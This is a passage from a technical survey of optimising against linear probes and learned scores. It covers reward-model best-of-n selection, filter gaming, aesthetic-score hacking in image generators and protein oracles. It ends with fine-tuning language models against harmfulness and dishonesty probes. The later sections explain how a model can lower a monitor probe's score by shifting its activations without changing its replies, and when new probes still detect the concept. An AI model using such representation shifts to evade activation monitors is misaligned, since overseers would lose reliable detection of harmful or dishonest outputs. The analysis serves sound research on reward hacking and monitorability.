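This guarantee is of little use at practical values of n, because Mₙ grows so slowly. If the embedding has 300 dimensions outside V, each with a variance of 1, and r = 0.75, the constant is more than 10 standard deviations of the true reward, while Mₙ is only 3.24 at n = 1,000. At moderate n, the penalty would do slight harm, lowering ρ from 0.80 to about 0.74, because an embedding's distance from V is the same whether the error raises or lowers its score. The penalty is more useful when a few samples are far more unusual than the rest, which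 is unlikely under a normal distribution but plausible for real text.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is. The researchers trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its squared error can serve as the penalty. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B and compared selection by reward, by reward minus penalty, and by lowest penalty alone. They repeated the test on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

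| Test | Reward: best n | Reward: n = 512 | Reward and penalty: best n | Reward and penalty: n = 512 | Penalty alone: best n | Penalty alone: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Selecting by reward alone eventually made results worse on all three tests. The linear model cannot explain this, because in that model quality never falls as n increases. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward worked best, so this reward model was of little use for choosing answers there.

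Part of the improvement comes from the format of the answers. The prompt required the answer on a final line in a fixed form, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations without that line. In one example, a correct and properly formatted answer ranked 976th of 1,000 by reward and first after the correction. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easy problems contain the right number but not all follow the format, so a simple check for the required line might have achieved some of the same gain. The improvement also depended on what the small network learned to predict. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0% with the reward model's activations and at most 74.9% with the outputs of a random network.

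### A probe against sycophancy

An early experiment used a linear probe to correct a reward model during selection. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They fitted the probe to a reward model's activations on about 400 labelled examples, and it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. They then chose among up to 32 replies by

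R − λS

where R is the original reward and S the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that λS varied 75% as much as R among replies to the same prompt.

If R and S were normal and uncorrelated, the combined score would have a correlation of 0.8 with R and −0.6 with S. By the formula for the gain, selecting by the combined score at n = 32, where Mₙ is 2.07, would then raise the reward by 1.66 standard deviations and lower the sycophancy score by 1.24. Selecting by R alone would raise the reward by 2.07, so the penalty would reduce the gain in reward by about a fifth.

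Papadatos and Freedman measured the effect on behaviour using a model's feedback on 300 poems. They compared how often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem with how often it did when the user claimed to dislike it. With the reward model UltraRM, the gap between these rates grew as n increased without the penalty, but shrank as n increased with it. With another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap shrank even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

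GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive, so the result does not depend on the probe's own score. However, in a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed 17.5% of its judgements when the two comments appeared in the opposite order, so the researchers averaged over both orders. One of the probe's training sets also consisted of feedback on poems, which made this an easy test of whether the probe generalises. The experiment did not measure whether the less sycophantic feedback was also better feedback.

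### Filtering training data

Developers of language models use similar classifiers on a much larger scale to choose web pages for training. Hugging Face used one to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. According to *fineweb edu classifier*, the developers froze the embedding and encoder layers of an existing text encoder and trained only a single-output classification head, using 450,000 ratings by Llama 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. With a threshold of 3, the classifier has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82%. The head may not be strictly linear, but the classifier is otherwise a probe on a frozen encoder.

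In *Choice on pretrained model and fine-tuning*, Hugging Face said it froze the encoder to help keep the classifier from fitting the noise in Llama's ratings, which was about one point in either direction. NVIDIA built comparable classifiers from the same encoder, but *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* describes them as fine-tuned, so their encoders may have changed during training.

Filters of this kind improve the resulting language models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies classifiers trained to separate a high-quality set of texts from a low-quality one. It finds that the filtered data help mainly because they are far from most of the low-quality set, not because they resemble the high-quality set. A linear score can select such data because it keeps rising beyond the average of the positive examples. In some cases, training on the filtered data worked better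 than training on the high-quality set itself. Such a score can be useful for removing bad pages even if it doesn't accurately measure the value of the rest.

The scores also depend on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two NVIDIA classifiers rose slightly more. About 6% of the rewritten pages reached FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 although the originals had scored 2 or less (the paper's abstract gives about 7%). In a separate sample covering 26 subject areas, average scores rose in all of them.

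Some of this rise may be deserved, because a well-organised page can be easier to learn from. But the labels probably also contributed. When people rated 100 pages by the same criteria, they scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

### Text written to pass the filter

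The calculations above assume that the outputs do not change in response to the filter. Web pages can change, because their authors may learn what scores highly. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious authors could exploit the higher scores given to Wikipedia's style, but their rewriting model had no access to the scores and was not optimised to raise them. None of the data-filter studies described here measures what happens when text is written or generated to raise the score. The 0.3-point rise came from a generic change of style, so deliberate attempts would probably raise scores further.

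Even a few such authors could have a noticeable effect. Suppose that 10% of ordinary pages pass a filter, and that 1% of all pages come from authors who have learned to pass it every time. Their pages then make up about 9% of the filtered data. A stricter threshold increases that share if these authors can still pass it. If only 1% of ordinary pages pass, the share rises to about 50%.

Developers could cause a similar problem themselves. Some already rewrite web pages in Wikipedia's style, but they normally do so after filtering. If they rewrote the pages before filtering, the filter would partly select for the effects of the rewriting.

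A generator can also adapt to the filter unintentionally if its developers train it on the outputs the filter selects. Suppose the retrained generator exactly reproduces the distribution of best-of-16 winners. Applying best-of-16 to it is then equivalent to best-of-256 on the original generator, and five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. If the original generator wrote a text once in a million samples and the probe scores it above everything else, that text would make up about 65% of the outputs after the fifth round, provided the first rounds included enough samples to find it.

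## Optimising images and proteins against a predictor on a frozen encoder

Training a generator to raise the score changes what it produces, unlike filtering, which only selects from its existing outputs. Image generation is the clearest case to study because one of its common rewards is a linear probe on a frozen encoder.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. A developer writing as RiversHaveWings (2021) fitted a linear regression to predict people's average ratings of photographs from CLIP embeddings. Moving embeddings along the regression's direction made generated pictures look more attractive.

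LAION built its predictor in the same way, and *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes two versions. Version 1 is a linear model fitted to 5,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures (LAION elsewhere gives the number as 4,000). Version 2 uses 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs with several ratings each. The developers also tried networks with nonlinear layers, which had slightly lower errors, but kept a linear model because, in their subjective view, it ranked web images best. That comparison used existing images, so it did not test how the models behave when a generator is optimised against them.

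Papers disagree about what the predictor is. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call it a linear model trained on 176,000 ratings, which counts only the AI-generated part of version 2's data. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call it a feedforward neural network trained on several sources. Both descriptions fit version 2. According to IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the head has five layers and about 928,000 parameters, but the nonlinear functions between the layers are commented out. A chain of linear layers is itself linear, so the head computes the same function as 768 weights and an offset. The code also scales each embedding to length 1 first, which gives

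score = w·h/‖h‖ + b

The version matters when comparing scores. About one in 40 web images with English captions scores 7 or more under version 1, while only about one in 3,800 scores 6.5 or more under version 2.

The ratings measure how much people like an image, and Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images are mostly artwork. A probe fitted to these ratings will therefore score images higher for looking like art. The experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator. Its developers trained version 1 of Stable Diffusion on web images that the probe scored 5 or more, so further training on the score is a second round of optimisation against the same probe.

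### From the score to the generator's weights

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model that starts from random noise and, guided by a text prompt, removes some of it at each of about 50 steps. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Researchers can train the model on the aesthetic score with or without a gradient through the frozen encoder.

Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, doesn't need one. It treats each denoising step as a decision and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. DDPO's gradient is the first term of the earlier equation for the average score, with log π(y) replaced by a sum of log-probabilities over the denoising steps. The method needs only a number from the encoder, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as the size of a compressed file.

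Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, passes the gradient from the score back through the frozen encoder, the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Let J describe how the embedding changes with the pixels, and G how the pixels change with the generator's weights θ. Then

∇s = GᵀJᵀg

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding. For an ordinary linear probe g is w. With embeddings scaled to length 1, only the part of w perpendicular to h counts, because lengthening h no longer changes the score.

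Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew out of control when it passed through many denoising steps. Passing it through only the last step gave the best results for the computation used. The resulting weight changes still affect the whole denoising process, and the images changed substantially only if the trained weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

A small training step moves the embedding of a given picture by an amount proportional to Kg, where K = JGGᵀJᵀ. The embedding therefore moves along w only if the generator can move it equally easily in every direction. The table shows how much this matters in the two-coordinate example from the section on steering, where w = (5.56, −4.44). It follows an average activation without the concept from (0, 0) to the probe's cutoff.

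| What the generator can easily change | K | Position at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates, in the combinations found in ordinary data | Σ | (1, 0) |
| Both coordinates independently | Identity | (0.61, −0.49) |
| Only the second coordinate | Second coordinate only | (0, −1.25) |

With K = Σ, training moves the average in the same direction as best-of-n does. In the last row, moving the irrelevant coordinate by 1.25 standard deviations takes the activation across the cutoff while the concept stays unchanged. When that coordinate is at −2.5, the activation scores as high as the average real example of the concept.

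Half of the natural examples at (0, −1.25) have the concept, so the probe has not made an ordinary classification error. They have it because, among natural examples, a low second coordinate suggests that noise has lowered the first one too. That inference fails for the generated example because the generator lowered the second coordinate directly. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal this failure, since held-out examples come from the natural distribution. A check for unusual embeddings may also miss it, because about 11% of natural examples without the concept lie at least as far from their average as (0, −1.25). The share falls to about one in 6,000 at (0, −2.5).

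Clark and colleagues produced a real case of this with an ordinary image classifier. They trained the generator on prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when the classifier labelled the picture "cat". The pictures kept the shape of a mouse but gained cat-like textures. The classifier's last layer is linear, but its developers trained that layer together with the rest of the network, so it is not strictly a probe.

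### Scores gained and images lost

Black and colleagues trained the generator on the names of 45 common animals. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 training images. A method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged and uses the predictor's gradient to steer each image during denoising reached 6.14, and took almost two minutes per image instead of four seconds.

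The published standard error implies that the original scores for "wolf" varied by about 0.21 from picture to picture. A rise of 0.68 is then about 3.2 standard deviations, which best-of-n would need roughly 1,000 samples per picture to match. (Rounding in the standard error leaves a range of about 200 to 10,000.)

Training also replaced naturalistic pictures with artistic drawings. Whether this is a failure is debatable. The prompt "wolf" does not ask for a photograph, and the raters liked artwork, so the generator may have learned the raters' preferences. But for a user who wanted a realistic wolf, the pictures got worse as their scores rose. The pictures in the paper come from checkpoints that the researchers picked by hand, from just before each model began to deteriorate.

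Clark and colleagues report that the original DDPO experiments used a faulty implementation of the aesthetic reward. They compare their method with a rerun by DDPO's developers, which reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 images. The figures for "wolf" may come from the faulty implementation, so 6.63 and 7.4 may not be points on the same learning curve.

Scores as high as 7.4 are rare. Of the 2.37 billion web images with English captions that LAION scored, only 625,000 reached 6.5. If the tail keeps falling as a normal distribution would, a few hundred reach 7.4. The probe was trained on far fewer rated pictures, so its predictions around 7.4 are mostly extrapolated from lower scores.

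DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, training first improved the pictures but eventually produced very similar, high-scoring ones. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran DDPO on the same 45 animal names for longer, with about 128,000 scored images. By the end, the generator drew much the same picture whichever animal the prompt named.

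These are two kinds of collapse. In diversity collapse, repeated samples for one prompt become alike. In semantic collapse, pictures for different prompts become alike, so the picture no longer depends on the request. One can measure both by splitting the variance of the pictures' embeddings:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt

Semantic collapse reduces the first term, and diversity collapse reduces the second. It is better to compute both with a different encoder from the reward's, since training may have produced changes that affect only the reward's encoder. Instead of computing these terms, both papers show sample images, which make the collapse obvious but do not reveal when it began or how it grew with the score.

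Both kinds of collapse can occur even with a perfectly accurate predictor, because the whole objective is the average of a score that does not depend on the prompt. That average is highest when the generator always produces its single best-scoring picture. With embeddings of length 1, the score has one maximum, where the embedding points in the same direction as w, and that maximum is the same for wolves and for ants.

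A score that depends on the prompt can fail in other ways. Clark and colleagues also trained the generator to raise the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and its prompt. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, this similarity is w·h, where w is the prompt's embedding and h is the picture's. It is therefore a linear score on a frozen encoder, with weights that come from text instead of ratings. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the similarity rose, but the pictures deteriorated after many training steps.

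A second predictor can provide a rough numerical check. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and used the LAION score only for evaluation. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to drop within 25,000 scored images. Clark and colleagues compared two other preference models, HPSv2 and PickScore. Both are versions of CLIP with retrained encoders, so neither is a probe on a frozen encoder. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. This does not show that the other four-fifths was error, because the two models may reward different but equally real qualities. They may also share some of CLIP's mistakes, in which case even the fifth that carried over could be partly false.

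### Limiting the drift

Deng and colleagues' own method, PRDP, adds a KL penalty with weight β. The best possible generator under this penalty produces each picture x for a prompt c with probability

π*(x | c) ∝ π₀(x | c) exp(s(x)/β)

where π₀ is the original generator. PRDP trains towards this distribution by drawing two pictures for the same prompt and adjusting the generator until the difference between their log-probability ratios equals the difference between their scores, divided by β. The unknown constant in the formula is the same for both pictures and cancels out.

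Under this formula, the penalty helps keep pictures matched to the prompt. Suppose that, given the prompt "wolf", the original generator is a billion times less likely to produce a particular high-scoring picture of a castle than a typical wolf. The castle becomes more likely than the wolf only if it scores more than β ln 10⁹, or 20.7β, higher. That is about 2.1 points with β = 0.1, which a castle is unlikely to gain, but only 0.2 points with β = 0.01, so semantic collapse becomes possible again. The penalty also protects variety, because it multiplies the original probabilities instead of discarding all pictures but one.

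The penalty reduces the gain in score. If the original scores for a prompt are normal with standard deviation σ, the average rises by σ²/β. For the wolves, σ is 0.21, so with β = 0.1 the average rises by 0.44 points, less than DDPO gained without a penalty. The right β depends on the units of the score, so a value that works for one reward may not work for another.

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, PRDP with β = 10 made each picture more attractive while keeping it recognisable as the requested animal. They compared PRDP with the penalty to DDPO without it, so the two runs differ in training method as well as in the penalty. The evidence in the main comparison is again a set of sample pictures.

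Early stopping limits drift without changing the reward. Black and colleagues stopped training by hand, and cite earlier findings that a KL penalty may work no better in practice. With this approach, someone has to notice when the pictures begin to deteriorate, and judge that independently of the score. It also applies one stopping point to all prompts, although the four prompts in the ImageReward experiment did not deteriorate at the same time.

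Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and shrinking the trained changes after training. They trained only a small set of added weights, so multiplying these by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the trained one. For a given HPSv2 score, shrinking preserved PickScore better than the other two methods. It can also be adjusted without retraining, whereas each strength of the KL penalty needs a new training run. The result is not decisive against KL penalties in general, because their penalty covered only the last denoising step and the test used preference models instead of the aesthetic predictor.

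They also tried to prevent diversity collapse by adding dropout to the aesthetic predictor, so that every evaluation ignored a random part of it. Diversity still collapsed, even with 95% of the units switched off. This is to be expected for a linear head, because dropout normally rescales the remaining units to keep their average contribution the same. The average of a linear score over all random choices of units is therefore the original score, so the optimiser gets noisier gradients but still climbs towards the same maximum.

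Averaging an ensemble has the same weakness, because the average of several linear probes on one encoder is another linear probe, with the average of their weights. Members fitted with only the random seed changed may be identical, since penalised linear regression has a single best solution. An ensemble needs members fitted to different samples of ratings or, better, built on different encoders.

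A conservative score goes further and subtracts a multiple k of the members' disagreement. If the members' weights have covariance C, moving the embedding one unit in direction v, starting from a point where they agree, changes the conservative score by

w·v − k√(vᵀCv)

The disagreement and the score both grow in proportion to the distance. Moving in direction v raises the penalised score only if this expression is positive, and then moving further always raises it more, however far the embedding already is from any rated picture. The penalty thus discourages movement in directions that the ratings determine poorly, but it does not limit movement in the others unless the embeddings are scaled in a way that limits it. It also cannot correct a preference that all members learned from the same ratings, such as the one for artwork.

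Clark and colleagues rewarded variety directly by adding a term for how much pictures in the same training batch differ from each other. A large weight on this term made the pictures more varied, but their aesthetic score fell and they became overly stylised. Any visual difference can increase the term, whether or not a user would value it.

*GARDO* (December 2025) combines several of these ideas. It applies the KL penalty only to samples whose reward appears uncertain, leaving the rest free to improve. It also gives extra reward to good samples that differ from others, and periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with a more recent version of the generator.

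This last step weakens the protection. If training reached the best possible generator before each replacement, and the penalty applied to every sample, then after m rounds the probabilities would be proportional to

π₀(x | c) exp(m s(x)/β)

Five rounds with β = 1 would therefore end in the same place as one round with β = 0.2. Only the gate can prevent over-optimisation in the long run, and it fails unless the badly overrated samples also look uncertain. In the two-coordinate example they may not, because a picture at (0, −1.25) is in a region with plenty of labelled examples, where probes fitted to different samples would give similar scores.

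### Predictors in protein design

Protein designers face the same problem but have less opportunity to inspect the result. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a designer might want a sequence that binds to a target or glows more brightly. Laboratory tests are slow, so designers fit a predictor, often called an oracle, to measured sequences and search for new sequences with high predictions. If the predictor is a linear regression on the embeddings of a frozen protein language model, it is a linear probe, like the aesthetic predictor. Designers can also train a whole network directly on the measured sequences, without a frozen encoder.

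Protein sequences are discrete, so a gradient cannot change an amino acid slightly in the way it changes a pixel. Search methods instead propose mutations or adjust a generator's probabilities, but they still quickly move beyond the sequences that have been measured. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 1.8 million variants with exactly two mutations, but about 10²⁶ with exactly ten. A predictor fitted to single and double mutants therefore has to extrapolate for almost every sequence considered by a search that allows many mutations.

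*Overconfident Oracles* (2025) examines this problem in published benchmarks, where researchers often use a predictor both to guide design methods and to judge them. It compares 12 design methods and finds that their ranking depends on the predictor, even when two predictors differ only in their random training seed. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to the predictors generalising poorly to sequences unlike their training data. It recommends adding biophysical measures of whether a designed sequence is a plausible protein.

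The disagreement between seeds is a useful warning that a linear probe would not give, because two linear regressions with the same data and penalty agree everywhere, including on sequences where both are wrong. The paper's results therefore support the general claim that predictors fail on designed sequences, but they do not measure how quickly a linear head on a frozen encoder fails. The earlier steering experiments with linear toxicity probes on ProGen2 do not measure this either, because they did not search for sequences with extreme scores.

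Autofocusing keeps the original measurements and refits the predictor as the search moves. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) proposed it in *Autofocused Oracles for Model-Based Design*. Each measured sequence xᵢ receives a weight

ωᵢ = p_design(xᵢ)/p_data(xᵢ)

which is how much likelier the current design distribution is to produce it than the distribution behind the original data. The predictor then minimises the weighted error, so the measurements most like the current designs count most.

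For example, suppose an embedding has one coordinate h, which follows a standard normal distribution in the data, and the true property is

y = h − h²/4

The property is highest at h = 2 and falls after that. A linear regression on the original data has a slope of 1, so a search guided by it keeps increasing h without limit. If the designs are instead normally distributed with mean μ and the same spread, the refitted slope is 1 − μ/2. It falls to 0.5 when the mean reaches 1 and to 0 when the mean reaches 2, so the search stops at the true optimum without any new measurements.

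As μ grows, fewer measurements carry meaningful weight. The effective number of data points, (Σωᵢ)²/Σωᵢ², is about ne^(−μ²) in this example. With 1,000 measurements, it is 368 at μ = 1 and 18 at μ = 2. At μ = 3 it would be about 0.1, leaving practically nothing to fit. Autofocusing can therefore correct a predictor near the edge of the data, but it cannot supply information about sequences far beyond it. Fannjiang and Listgarten's main experiments used neural networks to design superconducting materials, so they do not test linear heads on protein embeddings either.

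Computing the weights from embeddings instead of sequences creates a further problem. Reweighting assumes that the property depends on the input in the same way for designs as for the original data. This is reasonable for full sequences, since a sequence has the same property whoever proposes it. But two sequences can share an embedding and differ in the property, and a search may favour the worse one. At the activation (0, −1.25), for example, half of the natural examples have the concept, so reweighting them towards that point leaves the probe's prediction at 50%, although the generated example does not have the concept. Correcting that error requires measuring some of the designs.

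## Fine-tuning a language model by gradients through its own probe

When a probe takes a language model's own activations as input, fine-tuning can improve the model's score by changing how it represents a text, without changing the text. This can't happen with an image generator scored through a separate frozen encoder.

### How the score can fall on its own

Suppose a probe scores harmfulness at one layer of a language model, and a trainer wants to lower the scores. The trainer runs a reply through the model, computes a loss from the probe's score and differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights. The score's gradient is Gᵀw, where w is the probe's weight vector and G describes how the activation changes with the model's weights. This gradient reaches only the layers up to and including the one the probe reads.

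The example in the first section had w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and an activation h = (1.0, 0.3), which scores 1.2. The loss max(0, 1 + score) is then 2.2. Subtracting 0.44w moves the activation to (0.12, 0.74), where the score is −1 and the loss is zero. If the next layer computes Ah + c, adding 0.44Aw to c cancels the change exactly, and the model outputs the same words. Real layers rescale their inputs, so the cancellation would only be approximate, but a small error might not change any words.

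In the earlier equation for the average score, this kind of training uses only the term E[∇s(y)], which changes the score of a fixed output. The model has already chosen its words when the trainer computes the loss, and the gradient does not pass through that choice. Nothing in the probe loss directly makes harmless replies more likely. Replies change only if later layers respond differently to the altered activations. (A reward computed from a saved copy of the model rules out this shortcut, because training cannot change the copy's activations.)

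### Training against harmfulness and dishonesty

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is the most detailed study of this method. Libon and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct against a harmfulness probe. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against a dishonesty probe. Before training the Llama model against the probe, they had suppressed its refusals, so it complied with most harmful requests.

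The harmfulness probe was fitted to BeaverTails, a dataset of replies with safety labels. Each token was given the label of its whole reply, y = +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, so even "the" counted as harmful in a harmful reply. The fitting minimised the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y × score), where score is the probe's output.

At each training step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, with up to 256 tokens per reply. The researchers then updated the model with

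loss = max(0, 1 + score) + β × KL

The first term applies to the tokens of the replies. The second measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's on 16 ordinary exchanges, with β = 16 for Mistral and Qwen and β = 4 for Llama. It preserves the model's behaviour on benign requests while letting its response to harmful ones change. Training for harmlessness used a probe on layer 19, lasted at most 50 steps (800 replies), and changed only a small set of added weights. Training for dishonesty used probes on 16 layers and lasted at most 30 steps.

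The researchers compared a fixed probe with one that continued training on the changed activations after every step and one that was retrained from scratch each time. They also tried sets of probes, in which a text counts as harmless only if every probe classifies it as harmless. Some of these sets take a learned nonlinear transformation of the activations as input, so they are not strictly linear.

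With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the replies, as scored by StrongREJECT, stayed above 0.40 for both models and all types of probe. StrongREJECT is an automated rating from 0 to 1 of how much a reply helps with a harmful request. The table gives ratings on a separate set of 40 harmful requests. For each run, the researchers used the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

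| Training signal | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 pairs of good and bad replies, no probe | 0.11 | 0.59 |

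The gap between fixed probes and the others is large in every case, but smaller differences are less reliable. In another evaluation of the same models on the same 40 requests, the Llama model trained with one updated probe scored 0.35 instead of 0.22, so the data do not show whether updating a probe works better than refitting it from scratch. Sixteen probes may also not be much better than one, since changing the number of probes in a set from 1 to 64 on Mistral hardly changed the trade-off between harmfulness and performance.

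The last row of the table comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. In a comparison on Mistral using the same data for both methods, probe training did better than DPO with 500 to 1,000 pairs and about equally well with 5,000. Both achieved better trade-offs than steering the model without training it.

The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's stated belief with its answer under pressure to say something else. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the two do not contradict each other. It rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones, while performance on other tasks stayed close to the original model's. In one test, a user asked for a social media post with proof that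 the Earth is flat. The original model wrote one, while the model trained with a linear probe listed the usual claims and rebutted them.

These scores come from only 100 test cases, so each has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also used the same cases to pick the most honest version from up to 30 training steps, which tends to inflate the result. An improvement is likely, but the ranking of the three kinds of probe is uncertain.

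A model can be honest in this sense and still be inaccurate. When a trained model was asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, it instead defended the animal's existence, which matched its stated belief. But it also falsely claimed that a museum had first labelled the skeleton as *Diplodocus*, a long-necked plant eater.

### How the activations move

Libon and colleagues trained the Llama model against a fixed probe and plotted its activations during the first few steps. The activations shifted together in the direction −w. Harmful and benign replies stayed separate, but the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary and began to score as harmless.

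If training subtracts the same vector from every activation, all scores fall by the same amount. The probe still ranks texts as before, so its AUROC does not change, and a new offset b would fully repair the probe. For example, suppose w = (1, 0) and b = 0, harmful texts average (2, 1), and harmless ones average (−2, −1). Subtracting 4 from the first coordinate of every text moves the averages to (−2, 1) and (−6, −1). Their scores fall from 2 and −2 to −2 and −6, but the gap between them is still 4.

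Training could also move only the harmful texts, to (−2, 1). The first coordinate would then no longer separate the classes, so no change of offset could make the old probe work. The second coordinate would still separate them, so a refitted probe would need the weights (0, 1), at right angles to the original.

In the experiments, the benign replies moved too, probably because shifting all texts in the same way is an easy change for the model to make. One might have expected the second pattern, since the hinge loss has no gradient on texts that already score below −1. The KL term may also have helped preserve the harmful behaviour. Layers after the 19th receive gradients only from that term, which trains them to keep the original outputs on benign text despite the shift. If harmful texts shift in the same way, the same correction would restore their original outputs too.

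In Fel and colleagues' rerun of this set-up, however, the original probe's AUROC fell sharply. A common shift would lower every score by the same amount and leave AUROC unchanged, so training there must also have reduced the separation between the classes along w.

Updated and refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, which Libon and colleagues interpret as the probes following a moving representation. However, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, ten probes fitted to different samples from one model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. A large angle between two probes is therefore weak evidence that the concept's representation has moved.

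Updating the probe removes the benefit of shifting all scores equally, whatever the exact geometry. If all scores fall by 3, the next update can raise b by 3, and harmful replies will raise the loss again. The loss can then stay low only if the model represents its harmful replies so much like harmless ones that the probe cannot separate them, or if it stops writing harmful replies. The fall in harmfulness suggests that the model at least partly stopped writing them.

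It is less clear how the gradient produces this change, since it never rewards harmless words directly. Plausibly, training makes the activations of a harmful reply resemble those of a harmless one, and the later layers then continue the text as they would a harmless reply.

### Whether a new probe can still find the concept

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the changed models. For models trained against updated probes, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, their AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Harmfulness was just as easy to detect after training against a single fixed probe, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. In that case, a new probe would have revealed the failure, which did not show in the training loss.

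Each of these figures comes from the best layer of the model, and some later layers did become harder to read when probes started from scratch at every step. The main test used stored replies from BeaverTails and the equivalent dataset for dishonesty. In a further test on the prompts used for fine-tuning, the original model wrote the replies, and the harmfulness AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 after training. Both tests show that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text written by others, but neither measures how well a probe would detect the trained model's own harmful replies, which a monitor has to do.

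The result can also depend on the position of the activations a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models before and after ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its probes classified texts by authorship, and none were used in the training. Probes fitted before post-training to activations from the text being judged still worked afterwards with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even refitted probes did worse in four of six model families, and the separation between classes shrank by 0.38 to 0.90 standard deviations in the affected cases. The tests of harmfulness used the tokens of finished replies, where a concept may be easier to read than at the last position.

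Ordinary training can also make a concept easier to decode. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a probe's accuracy on facts given in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 when developers fine-tuned a base model on example conversations. The changes of 0.01 to 0.04 in AUROC after probe training are small by comparison, and there is no reason to attribute them specifically to the probe loss.

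Libon and colleagues also give an example in which the trained model answered a question about making a bomb with a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They present this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally be a false alarm, since the recipe is harmless and the probe may respond to a word that is common in dangerous texts.

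Information can remain in embeddings even when a probe that is updated during training no longer finds it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which their dataset had inferred from location and language. A second network kept learning to predict race from the embeddings, while the first learned to make those predictions fail. After 50 passes through the data, the second network was correct on 49.0% of tweets, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data after the encoder had stopped changing, reached 56.0%. On another task, the new classifier reached 63.1%. Without any attempt to hide race, accuracy on the two tasks was 64.5% and 71.5%, respectively.

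The classifiers in that study were small nonlinear networks, but a linear probe that is updated as the encoder changes has the same problem. It may fail only because it has not yet adapted to the encoder's latest changes. Harmfulness may have remained easier to decode than race partly because the pressure to hide it fell as soon as the language model's own replies became harmless. The tweets never changed, so the pressure to hide the author's race continued throughout training.

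### Empty replies and lost gains

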